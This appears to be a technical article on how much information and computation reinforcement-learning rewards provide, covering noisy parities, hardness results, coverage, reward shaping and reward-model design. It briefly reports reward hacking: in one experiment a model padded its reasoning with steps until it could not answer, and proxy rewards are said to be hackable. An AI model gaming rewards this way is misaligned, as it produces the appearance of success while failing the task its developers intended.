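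The information a model gains from reinforcement learning can be unusually useful because the reward depends only on success. Morris and colleagues argue that features of an attempt that lead to success correlate with the reward, while the effects of irrelevant features cancel out over many attempts. A written solution doesn't mark which of its features matter, so a model trained to predict it has to learn the author's phrasing along with the reasoning. This could explain why supervised training needed larger updates.

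Rewards that can carry more bits per attempt can even come with worse results. In Gernitis's experiment, the model started at 37.5% accuracy. It reached about 52% with one reward per attempt but only 43% with a teacher's score for every token. With a reward for each reasoning step, accuracy peaked at about 48% and then fell to zero, because the model learned to add steps until it ran out of space for an answer. The step rewards could carry more bits than a single pass or fail, but many of those bits were about how to score well rather than how to answer correctly. The experiment used one small model and short runs, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

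The low ceiling therefore matters most when the model has a lot to learn. If a pretrained model already solves a tenth of its problems, each reward can carry almost half a bit, and a few hundred well-chosen bits may be enough to make success much more common. A model learning a language from pass-or-fail rewards alone would need a vast number of bits, and its first attempts would almost never pass. So pretraining makes reinforcement learning easier by reducing how many bits the model still needs and increasing how many each reward carries.

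The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges that a model may not reach the ceiling and that some bits are worth more than others. Its best guess is that reinforcement learning produces deep skill in the tasks it covers but less breadth than pretraining does. The small updates that succeeded on maths are compatible with this guess but don't test it, because Morris and colleagues measured only maths.

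### The same ceiling for every learner

The ceiling h(p) is a Shannon quantity, so it depends only on the probability of each reward, not on how much work it takes to use the bits. The counting argument applies to every training algorithm, however much computation the algorithm uses, so a faster computer cannot extract two bits from a pass-or-fail reward.

Suppose the lock has a 256-bit key and the reward on each attempt is the next bit of the key. After 256 attempts, the agent has the whole key. If the rewards instead spell out f(key), where f is a one-way function that maps each key to a different 256-bit string, they carry just as many bits, but a computationally bounded agent cannot feasibly work out the key. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) likewise distinguishes delivered information from usable information, and measures the gap by the number of extra answers a learner has to check.

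A few bits can also unlock many more, as the 256-bit key does for the army's million bits of encrypted orders. Similarly, a few bits of reward might unlock a skill that a pretrained model already has but rarely uses, though this is only an analogy.

A reward can even be more informative to an observer with less computing power. An observer with unlimited time can decrypt the 40-bit lock's display and predict the reward for every guess, so it learns nothing from the rewards. An agent that cannot decrypt the display learns all 40 bits when a guess opens the lock.

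## When is a reward informative in principle but impossible to learn from?

A count of bits gives a lower limit on how many attempts a learner needs, but not on how long it must compute to learn from them. A problem has a *computational-statistical gap* if the data determine the answer but no known algorithm can find it from them in a feasible time. Suppose each pair of people in a network of a million is acquainted with probability one half, and someone secretly introduces 50 of the people to one another. They are almost certainly the only group of 50 who all know each other, so the data identify them. But the known fast algorithms can find such a group only if it has about 1,000 members or more.

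### The lock with random parities

The lock that gives noisy parities as hints has the same kind of gap. Without noise, it would be easy to open, because each hint would be a linear equation about the key, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Suppose the lock shows parity 1 for positions 1, 3 and 4 of a four-bit key, and parity 0 for positions 1 and 3. Adding the two equations cancels bits 1 and 3, so bit 4 is 1. If positions 3 and 4 have parity 0, bit 3 is also 1, and so is bit 1. If positions 2 and 3 have parity 1, bit 2 is 0 and the key is 1011.

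*Gaussian elimination* does this systematically for any number of equations. It needs n independent hints to find an n-bit key, and a set of n + 10 random hints contains n independent ones more than 99.9% of the time. According to *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), solving m equations in n unknowns takes time proportional to m·n². For 266 hints about a 256-bit key, that is about 17 million simple steps, which a computer can do in less than a second.

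Noise ruins this method because adding hints together also adds their errors. If one hint in ten is wrong, the sum of two hints is wrong 18% of the time. For a 256-bit key, Gaussian elimination typically adds about 128 hints to find each bit, and the result is right 50.00000000002% of the time.

The noisy hints still determine the key. An observer with unlimited time could compare every possible key with 1,000 hints. The true key would agree with about 900 of them, and the chance that any of the other keys agrees with 850 or more is below 2⁻¹³⁰.

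A faster method is to pick 256 hints, assume they are all correct, solve the equations and test the result. The chance that all 256 are correct is about one in 500 billion. A computing cluster could make that many tries, so a 256-bit key is too short to be safe at this noise level. For a 1,024-bit key, the chance falls to about 10⁻⁴⁷. Better methods exist, but nobody has published one that runs in polynomial time.

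Cryptographers call this problem *learning parity with noise*. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) states the usual assumption that, for large enough keys, no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, recovers a random key with a constant probability of success. *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) reports that researchers widely expect the problem to stay hard even if the error rate for an n-bit key is only about 1/√n, or 1% for a 10,000-bit key. The problem becomes easier if the key has few ones. If a 256-bit key has only three ones, for example, there are about 2.8 million keys to check.

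Gradient descent fails even without noise. Suppose a neural network receives a subset of positions and has to predict the parity of a hidden n-bit key's bits at those positions. Each of the 2ⁿ possible keys defines a different function from subsets to parities, and any two of these functions are uncorrelated because they agree on exactly half the subsets. The squared correlations of any fixed function with all of them therefore sum to at most a constant, so a typical correlation is about 2^(−n/2). The gradient depends on the key only through such correlations. At n = 256 they are around 2⁻¹²⁸, far smaller than the random error in a gradient averaged over any feasible number of examples. The gradient therefore provides almost no information about the key, even if the network can represent the right function.

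The problem also becomes easy if the agent can choose the subsets. Suppose the agent submits a subset and receives its parity as the reward. Without noise, it can submit one position at a time and recover a 256-bit key in 256 attempts. With 10% noise, it can submit each position 21 times and take the most common reward. This takes 5,376 attempts and recovers the whole key more than 99.9% of the time.

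Repeating a query does not help if the lock always returns the same wrong answer for the same subset. The agent can instead query many random subsets, each with and without a particular position. Comparing the two answers gives that position's bit correctly 82% of the time, and a majority vote over many pairs identifies the bit reliably. A parity reward carries at most 0.53 bits whoever chooses the subset, but an agent that chooses can pick subsets whose answers it knows how to use.

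### Rewards that require solving a puzzle

In reinforcement learning theory, an environment consists of *states*, and each action moves the agent to another state and may earn a reward. The *value* of a state is the total reward that the best policy is expected to earn from there. Most interesting environments have too many states to visit them all, so theorists often assume that values are linear, meaning each is a weighted sum of d known features of the state. For example, the value of a chess position might be a weighted sum of the number of pieces of each kind. Earlier work had shown that the number of samples an agent needs is then only polynomial in d, however many states there are.

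*Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2022) proves that the computation can still be infeasible. The proof starts from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not-x₂ or x₃", and the task is to set each variable to true or false so that every clause holds. The proof uses a version in which the formula has at most one solution.

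In their environment, a state is an assignment of true or false to all v variables. The agent sees the first clause that its assignment violates and must flip one of the three variables in it. At least one of them differs from the solution, so some action always brings the agent closer, but the agent does not know which. The episode ends when it reaches the solution or after H steps. The agent then receives a reward of 1 with probability

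g = (1 − (l + D)/(H + v))ʳ,

and otherwise 0. Here l is the number of steps taken, D is the number of variables that are still wrong, and H = vʳ.

With v = 100 and r = 8, the best policy earns the reward almost every time. An agent that runs out of steps earns it with probability at most 10⁻¹¹², so in practice it will never see a reward until it solves the formula. The values are linear in features of the current state because g is a polynomial in the bits of the solution, which the unknown weights encode.

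A fast learning algorithm for such environments would also solve 3-SAT formulas. To solve a formula, one could simulate its environment without knowing the solution, by always giving a reward of 0 when the steps run out. A fast learner would almost never detect the difference, and if it learned a good policy, following that policy would lead to the solution. So unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem with quickly checkable solutions has a fast randomised algorithm, no polynomial-time learner can reliably get within 1/4 of the best value in every environment of this kind. This holds even if the learner can query the reward and next state for any state and action without having to reach that state first.

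*Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023) strengthened this to an exponential bound. In the earlier environment, the reward for running out of steps was large enough that a learner with much more than polynomial time could use it to find the solution. The new environment forces the agent to flip many variables in each round, which makes that reward exponentially small. The proof assumes the *randomised exponential time hypothesis*, that solving 3-SAT takes time exponential in the number of variables, even for randomised algorithms.

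The difficulty depends on the rewards being random, as it did with the parities. If rewards and transitions are both deterministic, a known algorithm solves the problem in time proportional to d·H. In the 2022 environment, the agent could work out how many variables were still wrong from an exact reward of 10⁻¹¹², but it learns nothing when the reward is instead 1 with probability 10⁻¹¹².

Karimi and Tan (2025), in *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability*, found that the problem stays hard under a stronger assumption than linear values for the best policy alone. Under *partial q^π-realizability*, values are linear for every policy in a given set, and the learner only has to match the best policy in that set. The problem is hard for sets of greedy policies, which always take the action with the highest score, and for sets of softmax policies, which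 choose higher-scoring actions more often. If the values of every possible policy are linear, fast algorithms exist for learners with a simulator.

| Result | Policies with linear values | Assumption | Running times ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kane and colleagues, 2022 | the best policy | NP ≠ RP | polynomial in d |
| Kane and colleagues, 2023 | the best policy | randomised exponential time hypothesis | up to about exp(min(d, H)^¼) |
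| Karimi and Tan, greedy | all in the set | P ≠ NP | polynomial in H and the numbers of features |
| Karimi and Tan, softmax | all in the set | randomised exponential time hypothesis | up to about exp(d^⅓) |

### Is exploring harder than predicting?

Supervised learning is also intractable in the worst case for many useful kinds of model, including neural networks, yet it often works well in practice. In *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) therefore asked whether reinforcement learning would still be hard if prediction were easy.

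The environments studied have a few hidden states and many possible observations of each, such as a building with a few rooms and countless camera images of them. In the prediction task, the learner receives observations with labels that depend on the hidden state. In the exploration task, it receives no labels or rewards and has to find policies that reach every hidden state.

The paper's simplest example has two steps and one hidden bit b. Each observation contains a random subset of positions and the parity of a secret key's bits at those positions, with b and some noise added. It also contains an encrypted copy of b, so in principle the observation determines the state. The agent's action can flip b between the two steps, and the agent has to know b to reach a chosen state reliably.

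Suppose each parity is right 51% of the time once b is removed, and the learner in the prediction task also gets a label that equals b 75% of the time. Adding the label to the parity cancels b and leaves a parity that is right 50.5% of the time. In the exploration task, the learner can cancel b only by adding the two observations from the same episode, after allowing for its own action. The sum contains the noise from both observations, so it is right only 50.02% of the time.

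Golowich and his co-authors assume that the time needed to learn noisy parities grows faster than any polynomial as the hints get closer to random coin tosses. Under this assumption, they use a longer, more complicated environment to prove that exploration can take longer than prediction by any chosen polynomial factor.

A second theorem, about learning from rewards, shows that in some environments an agent needs exponential time or exponentially accurate predictions, even with a subroutine that solves any prediction problem it can pose. In these environments, every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same mix of hidden states, so comparing what follows different actions won't give the agent labels worth predicting. This theorem assumes strong ciphers instead of noisy parities.

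Golowich and colleagues show that learning from rewards does reduce to prediction when the agent already has data that cover all the relevant situations, when its actions have predictable effects, or when the task has only one step. One-step tasks are easy because random actions explore them well, but only if there are few possible actions. If the single action is a written answer of 1,000 tokens, random answers will almost never be correct.

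### What the starting policy contributes

In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) analysed how much it helps to start from a pretrained model rather than one that writes random tokens. They count the responses the algorithm sends to be scored separately from those it samples from the model.

They measure *coverage*, which is how much probability the starting policy already gives to good behaviour, by a coefficient:

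C = max over prompts x and responses y of π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

where π₀ is the starting policy and π* is the best policy after a penalty for moving away from π₀. A large C means poor coverage. If the best policy nearly always gives a response that the starting policy gives once in a million attempts, C is about a million.

An algorithm can learn from few rewards even when coverage is poor. In a simplified model where only the last layer changes, a known method needs a number of rewards polynomial in the number of features, whatever C is, but nobody knows how to run it quickly. Foster and colleagues prove that in the worst case, any algorithm must either have a substantial fraction of all possible responses scored or draw at least about C samples from the model, up to a ceiling set by the penalty. In their construction, one hidden response earns a high reward, and an algorithm can find it by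 searching an exponentially large space of model parameters or by sampling until it turns up.

They also give an algorithm, SpannerSampling, that needs few rewards and runs in time polynomial in C. It samples many responses but requests scores only for those whose features differ enough from those of earlier responses. It then fits a reward model to the scores and uses the model to decide which further samples to keep. The computational-statistical gap therefore closes in this simplified setting when coverage is good.

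Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, obtained similar results for answers of N tokens with k choices for each token. If the starting model gives the correct answer with probability α, the number of rewards needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/α. If the model does no better than random, the number can grow as kᴺ. If a reward after each token shows whether the answer is correct so far, kᴺ falls to about N·k, because the model has to find only the next correct token at each step. For a 256-bit key with one bit per token, that means about 512 rewards instead of 2²⁵⁶.

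On most problems in the maths test MATH500, the language model Qwen3-8B gave correct answers a higher probability than its base version did, but the estimated probability was zero for both models on the hardest problems.

Good coverage at the start can disappear during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) constructs a task in which the starting policy gives the best response at least one time in six. Basic policy-gradient training increases the average reward at every step, but at first it shifts probability to other good responses and makes the best one exponentially unlikely. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps, even with exact gradients and a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

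This cannot happen when training on a single pass-or-fail problem, because the average reward is then the probability of a correct response. For graded rewards, Huang and colleagues recommend strongly penalizing moves away from a reference policy and regularly resetting that reference to the latest policy. They prove that, with these changes, the number of samples and steps that several common training methods need depends on the starting coverage.

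### Experiments with deliberate exploration

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's internal representations could guide its search. Its method, RepExp, starts with a large pool of answers to a problem, repeatedly picks the answer whose representation differs most from those already picked, and sends the selected answers to a verifier. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this made verification over 50% more efficient than random selection on two maths tests, a programming test and a number puzzle. Efficiency here depends on how many answers the verifier checks before it finds a correct one.

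The benefit was largest on hard problems. On the hardest number puzzles, the model Phi-4 needed about a third as many checks. Weak models such as Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct gained nothing or got worse, possibly because their representations were less informative. In a test on protein sequences, the average number of checks fell from 240.3 to 6.7, but the test used software predictions of whether a protein was plausible instead of laboratory tests.

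Tuyls and colleagues also added a bonus for unusual answers to the reward during training. On AIME 2024, a difficult maths contest, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way needed 80 attempts per problem to solve as many problems as a model trained with standard GRPO did with 256. With many attempts per problem, standard GRPO did worse than the untrained model. However, the contest has only 30 problems.

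These results are consistent with the theory. Selecting from a pool reduces the number of answers that need to be scored, but not the number the model has to write, and it can't find a correct answer that isn't in the pool. Tuyls and colleagues note that GRPO and similar methods make no progress if the starting model almost never earns a reward.

### Predicting a reward and earning it

A reward that checks a solution can be easy to predict from behaviour and still hard to earn. One example is the lock described earlier, which displays f(key) for a one-way function f. With a 256-bit key, anyone who sees the display can predict the reward for any guess, but nobody can feasibly find the key. The 3-SAT environment is similar, since checking an assignment takes one pass through the formula.

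V-information, the reduction in prediction loss for a fixed class of predictors, measures only the first of these abilities, and its value depends on who makes the attempts. If a designer who knows the key makes half the attempts with the right key and half with random ones, the display and the attempt together carry 1 bit of usable information about the reward. With the same lock, reward and predictors, they carry about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁵ bits if an agent makes all the attempts by guessing at random. When a policy almost never succeeds, V-information is close to zero for any reasonable class of predictors, because always predicting failure is almost never wrong.

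Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu draw a similar contrast for language models. Earlier work showed that an agent can fit a reward model using a number of attempts that is polynomial in the answer's length. They prove that the agent may still have to score exponentially many attempts to find correct answers, whether it uses the true reward or the fitted model. An accurate reward model is therefore not evidence that the agent can learn the task.

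This suggests that a designer should measure V-information both on a set of attempts that includes known good solutions and on the agent's attempts alone. If the value is high with the known solutions but near zero without them, the reward is probably clear but the agent has poor coverage. If both values are near zero, the reward may be too noisy, or too complicated for the chosen predictors.

### How much do worst-case results say about real tasks?

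The theorems about 3-SAT show that no fast algorithm works in every environment of a certain kind, but fast algorithms could still exist for most environments that anyone cares about. The Computational Complexity blog post *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) points out that existing tools can often solve or approximate practical instances of problems in the same class as 3-SAT, such as route planning. The example with 100 variables and r = 8 needs about 2 × 10¹⁶ features, while a standard solver would solve a 100-variable formula almost instantly.

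Noisy parities are stronger evidence in one respect, because they appear hard for typical keys, not just specially chosen ones. But few real tasks resemble random parities. Golowich and colleagues argue that a separation from supervised learning is more informative than an ordinary worst-case bound, which would wrongly suggest that prediction is the main obstacle. Even so, they had to design their environments to make exploration hard.

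All these results also depend on unproved assumptions. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) describes a public attempt to settle whether P equals NP with AI agents, which had not come noticeably closer to an answer by late November. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports speculation about unpublished results. If P equaled NP, the 3-SAT bounds would no longer hold. Noisy parities would also have a polynomial-time solution, because checking how many hints a key fits is quick, though that solution might still be too slow to use.

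For a real task, the pass rate of the starting model is more direct evidence than any of these theorems. If the model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a designer can estimate how much compute it would take to train on those successes. If it never succeeds in 10,000 attempts, the designer can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the pass rate is below about 3 in 10,000. The true rate could be one in 100,000, which more sampling would reveal, or 2⁻²⁵⁶, which no feasible amount of sampling would reveal.

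## How should rewards be designed for agents with limited compute?

When an agent cannot feasibly learn from the true reward, the designer can give it a different one. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argue in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* that designers should often do this, because nearly every practical agent has limits and the best reward depends on those limits. The reward that guides the agent's behaviour can differ from the goal the designer uses to evaluate it.

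### The optimal reward problem

Suppose a designer has an agent A with fixed limits, such as a maximum planning depth, and a set of rewards to choose from. Given a reward R, the agent produces a history h of observations and actions. The designer scores this history by the true reward, U(h). The *optimal reward* is

R* = the R that maximises E[U(h)], where h is the history that A produces when it pursues R.

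If the set includes the true reward, R* does at least as well as the true reward. R* can be strictly better for a limited agent, but an agent without limits gains nothing from it, because it already gets the highest possible score by pursuing the true reward.

Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, gives the example of a chess program that earns a reward for capturing the queen as well as for winning. The designer only wants it to win, but a win may be too many moves away for the program to plan for it or learn from it.

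In the first experiment by Sorg and colleagues, a simulated bird looks for worms in a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The true reward is 1 per worm. The bird plans d moves ahead, and sometimes d must be at least eight for it to find a plan that reaches the worm. If d is smaller, every plan can look equally worthless, and the bird then moves at random.

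The researchers added a bonus of 1 − 1/c for an action that the bird last took in the same square c steps ago, which makes the bird search the corridors systematically. For each planning depth, they looked for the best weights on the bonus and the true reward. At intermediate depths, the bonus helped the bird eat many more worms, in some cases at least as many as a bird that looked two moves further ahead with only the true reward. At depth 0 the bird does not plan, so no reward can help it. At depth 8 or more, the true reward is already optimal.

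In three other experiments, the bird had unlimited planning depth but a flawed picture of its surroundings. The table shows the average number of worms it ate per step.

| The bird's limit | Random moves | True reward | Best reward found | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cannot see distant worms | 0.0060 | 0.0000086 | 0.0745 | 0.1153 |
| cannot tell two dark squares apart | 0.0044 | 0.0138 | 0.0895 | 0.0903 |
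| misunderstands the wind from a fan | 0.0018 | 0.0335 | 0.0806 | 0.0826 |

The reference in the first row is an agent that remembers which corridors it has checked. In the other two rows, it is the best route around the obstacle.

When the bird could not see distant worms, pursuing the true reward was far worse than moving at random. The best reward weighted the bonus almost seven times as heavily as eating worms.

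In the dark-room experiment, the bird's model treats the two dark squares as one, so the bird expects to sometimes come out on the far side and keeps entering and leaving on the near side. The best reward penalises visits to places where the bird's predictions are often wrong, so the bird learns to walk around the room. The same reward scored 0.0782 without adjustment in the fan experiment.

### Paying for the search

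The researchers found these rewards by simulating the agents many times, and they did not count the computation this took. *Strong Mitigation* (Bratman, Singh and colleagues, 2012) therefore distinguishes two claims. *Weak mitigation* means that a better reward than the true one exists for a limited agent. *Strong mitigation* means that the designer benefits even if the search for that reward uses part of the agent's own computing budget.

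The agent has a planner that chooses actions and a critic that adjusts the planner's reward to increase the true reward. In a small grid task, this agent outperformed an ordinary planner when the budget was below about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With a larger budget, it was better to use all of it for deeper planning, and an ordinary planner that looked 11 moves ahead was optimal.

The threshold varied between tasks. With a planner that samples possible futures, it was about 8 milliseconds in a larger grid and 2 milliseconds in a grid with dark rooms. If the planner also had to learn how these grids worked, the two-part agent did better at every budget tested. But in a taxi-driving task, the best critic did well at budgets below 4 milliseconds when the planner had a correct model, but poorly when the planner was still learning one. The researchers suggest that the planner's changing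 behaviour misled the critic.

The method was also tested on the board game Othello, where the critic learned how much each square was worth. At the largest setting, this nearly doubled the time per decision. Even so, for the same computing time, the two-part agent did better against a fixed opponent than an ordinary planner did.

### A lock that gives partial credit

The lock is much easier to open if it gives one point for each matching bit. With a 40-bit key, the agent can first submit 40 zeros, and the score is the number of zeros in the key. It then submits 39 guesses with a single one, in positions 1 to 39. If a guess scores one point more than the first, the key has a one in that position. If it scores one point less, the key has a zero. After these 40 tries, the agent can work out the last bit from the number of zeros and open the lock on the 41st.

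An agent that can compute more needs fewer tries. After 20 random guesses, there is a more than 99% chance that only one key fits all the scores, but the simplest way to find it is to check every possible key.

| Feedback and method | Tries, including the one that opens the lock | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| all-or-nothing reward, guessing keys in turn | about 550 billion on average | very little per try |
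| total score, single-bit changes | at most 41 | very little |
| total score, random guesses | about 21 | checking up to 1.1 trillion keys |
| a separate mark for each bit | at most 2 | very little |

To give partial credit, the designer has to know the key. Suppose the designer has only f(key), where f is a one-way function that never gives two keys the same output. Anyone can check a complete guess by applying f to it, but no fast program can compute the partial score from f(key). If one existed, anyone could use it to find an n-bit key in about n steps, and f would not be one-way. So for some tasks, computing a reward that guides the agent is as hard as finding the solution, even though checking the solution is easy.

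### Shaping that preserves the best policy

Extra rewards can also change which policy is best. In a 1998 experiment, an agent controlling a simulated bicycle received rewards for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add rewards without this risk.

Their method, *potential-based shaping*, gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

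F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the *discount factor*, the share of its value that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its face value.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) explains the method with a row of squares in which an agent loses 1 point per step and earns 100 for reaching the goal. If every step towards the goal earns 3 extra points, a step forward gains 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the agent can earn more by going back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 per square towards the goal, a step back also loses those 3 points. A step forward and back then loses 2 points in total, as it did without shaping.

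The general proof uses Q(s,a), the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally afterwards. The extra rewards cancel between one step and the next, so that only the potential of the starting state remains:

Q_shaped(s,a) = Q(s,a) − Φ(s).

Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in a state, so their ranking does not change and the best policy stays the best.

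Shaping can still affect how quickly an agent finds that policy. The ideal potential is V(s), the value of the best action in s. With this potential, the expected shaped reward of an action is Q(s,a) − V(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one, so an agent that looks only one move ahead would act optimally. But a designer who knew V would already have solved the task, so in practice the potential has to be an estimate. In one of the original tests, each move across a grid succeeded 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of the number of moves needed, and the potential is minus that number. A square at distance ten from the goal therefore has a potential of −12.5.

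Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as one without shaping that starts with the potential added to its initial Q estimates. In effect, shaping gives the learner a first guess about which states are good. How much this helps depends on the guess and the task. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* reports that potential-based shaping sped up learning only marginally on a humanoid robot, although the size of the shaping rewards needed less careful tuning than with ordinary shaping.

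Preserving the best policy can even be a disadvantage for a limited agent. Sorg points out that the best shaping reward is suboptimal for some agents. For example, the bird in the dark-room experiment finds the best policy in its own mistaken model. The proof applies to that model too, so no potential defined on the squares the bird can distinguish would stop it from planning to go through the room. The reward that helped the bird did so by making a different policy optimal in its model.

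### Rewards that change with the learner

A fixed reward may also stop being useful as the agent learns. Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2024), in *Informativeness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a measure of how much a reward would improve a learner's current policy. It requires an expert policy, which need not be perfect. For a learner that considers only immediate rewards, the measure is

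I(R) = E[w(s) · π(a|s) · (A(s,a) − Ā(s)) · (R(s,a) − R̄(s))].

π is the learner's policy, and the average is over the states the learner visits and the actions it takes there. The weight w(s) is how often the expert visits state s. A(s,a) is the *advantage* of action a, meaning how much better or worse the expert would do if its first action were a instead of one chosen by its own policy. Ā(s) and R̄(s) are the average advantage and reward of the learner's actions in s. The measure is high when the reward favours actions that are better than the learner's usual ones, in states both the learner and the expert visit.

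Suppose there is one state and two actions. The better action's advantage is 1 higher than the other's, and its reward is 1 instead of 0. If the learner chooses the better action with probability p, the measure is 2p²(1−p)², which is 0.125 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0002 when p is 0.99 or 0.01. An undecided learner therefore learns much more from the same reward than one that almost always or almost never chooses the better action.

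Devidze and colleagues use a method in which, each round, the expert chooses the reward with the highest I(R) and the learner updates its policy. They prove that a learner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward matches an optimal expert after a number of rounds at most proportional to the number of actions.

The first test used a learner that had to cross a grid of four rooms within 30 moves and originally earned a reward only at the goal. To keep the new rewards easy for people to understand, the expert had to give each action the same reward throughout a block of up to nine squares. The rewards also had to keep the expert's policy optimal. Over 40 runs, the learner reached optimal behaviour much faster than with the original reward or with an earlier method that ignores the learner's policy. The advantage was larger for a group of learners that started with different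 bad habits at the doorways. A second task, in which the learner had to collect a key before going to a goal, gave similar results.

Both tasks are small, and Devidze and colleagues warn that changing rewards could make learning unstable. The method also needs a good expert policy, which limits it to tasks that someone can already do fairly well, such as those in educational games for people. In *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze (2024) also develops a method in which the agent designs its own rewards as it learns, without an expert.

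### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

Developers usually judge a reward model for language models by its *accuracy*, the proportion of pairs of responses that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that how fast a language model learns also depends on the *reward variance*, which is how widely the scores vary among the responses that the current policy is likely to write.

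In this example, a policy writes one of three responses with equal probability and almost never writes a fourth.

| Response, from best to worst | Probability | Score from model 1 | Score from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 1/3 | 0.99 | 0.2 |
| C | 1/3 | 0.98 | 0.6 |
| D | almost 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while model 2 gets B and C the wrong way round. But the reward variance is only 0.00007 under model 1 and 0.107 under model 2. If the policy has one adjustable parameter for each response, policy-gradient training raises the parameter for A in proportion to A's probability times the difference between A's score and the average score. This product is 0.0033 under model 1 and 0.133 under model 2, so training with the less accurate model at first moves the policy toward A about 40 times as fast.

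Some training methods divide the scores in each batch by their standard deviation. That would remove the difference in this example, but it would also magnify any errors in model 1's closely spaced scores.

Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time rises tenfold. The result applies to improvements in both the true reward and the proxy, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

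The lock's two rewards also differ in variance. With the all-or-nothing reward, the reward for a random guess at a 40-bit key has a variance of about 9 × 10⁻¹³. With partial credit, scaled so that the highest score is also 1, the variance is about 0.006.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and treated a strong existing reward model as the true reward. They compared the true reward with five less accurate reward models and with a version of itself that kept the ranking but reduced the differences between scores. They put all the scores on the same scale.

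| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses |
|---|---|---|
| five trained reward models | 0.314 to 0.630 | 59% to 66% |
| true reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| true reward with smaller differences | 0.111 | 100% |

The version with smaller differences improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the gains from a proxy level off sooner, and reward hacking can reverse them. The best reward can therefore depend on how long the designer can train the model, as in the optimal reward problem.

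After one pass, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true reward, and an average of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers built to be accurate but slow.

In another experiment, they trained several language models with four public reward models, and which one worked best depended on the language model. One reward model had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in the true reward. Ranking reward models without considering the language model being trained can therefore be misleading.

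### Marks for each step or only for the result

A designer can also score each step of an attempt (a *process reward*) instead of only the result (an *outcome reward*). Collecting step scores can require a lot of human work. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) show in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that these scores are often statistically unnecessary, because a learner can work them out from each attempt's total score.

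Suppose many students answer 20 true-or-false questions at random, and the teacher records only their total marks. A learner can look for the marks per question that best fit all the totals, and then use them to estimate the total for any new set of answers. For attempts of H steps, the error of such an estimate is at most about

H^(3/2) · √(C · log(|𝓡|/δ) / N),

with probability at least 1 − δ. N is the number of attempts in the data and |𝓡| is the number of possible reward functions that the learner considers. C measures coverage, in this case how much more often the new policy takes any particular action in any particular state than the policy that produced the data.

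In the quiz, C is only 2, because half the students give any particular answer to a question. Earlier analyses often compared whole attempts, and their version of C would be about a million, because only about one student in a million gives any particular set of 20 answers.

Mistakes in the estimated marks for individual steps can cancel out in one total, but they show up in others if many different beginnings lead to the same state and many different endings follow it. Outcome rewards therefore need no more data than process rewards, up to factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps.

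This result is less useful for a language model that writes one token at a time. The model's state is all the text so far, so two different beginnings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that C is then essentially as large as for whole attempts. The result also concerns data already collected, whereas an agent that receives marks during training can use them to decide what to try next. This can make an exponential difference when the starting policy has poor coverage, as Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu showed for rewards after each token.

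The theorem also allows unlimited computation, since it assumes that the learner can find the best-fitting marks however long that takes. Finding them is easy in the lock with partial credit, because 40 random guesses almost always give 40 independent linear equations about the key's bits. For more complicated rewards, there may be no fast method. Jia and colleagues conclude that if process rewards work better in practice, the limitations of current algorithms are the likely cause. A learner with limited compute may still need the marks for each step, even if unlimited computation could recover them from the totals.

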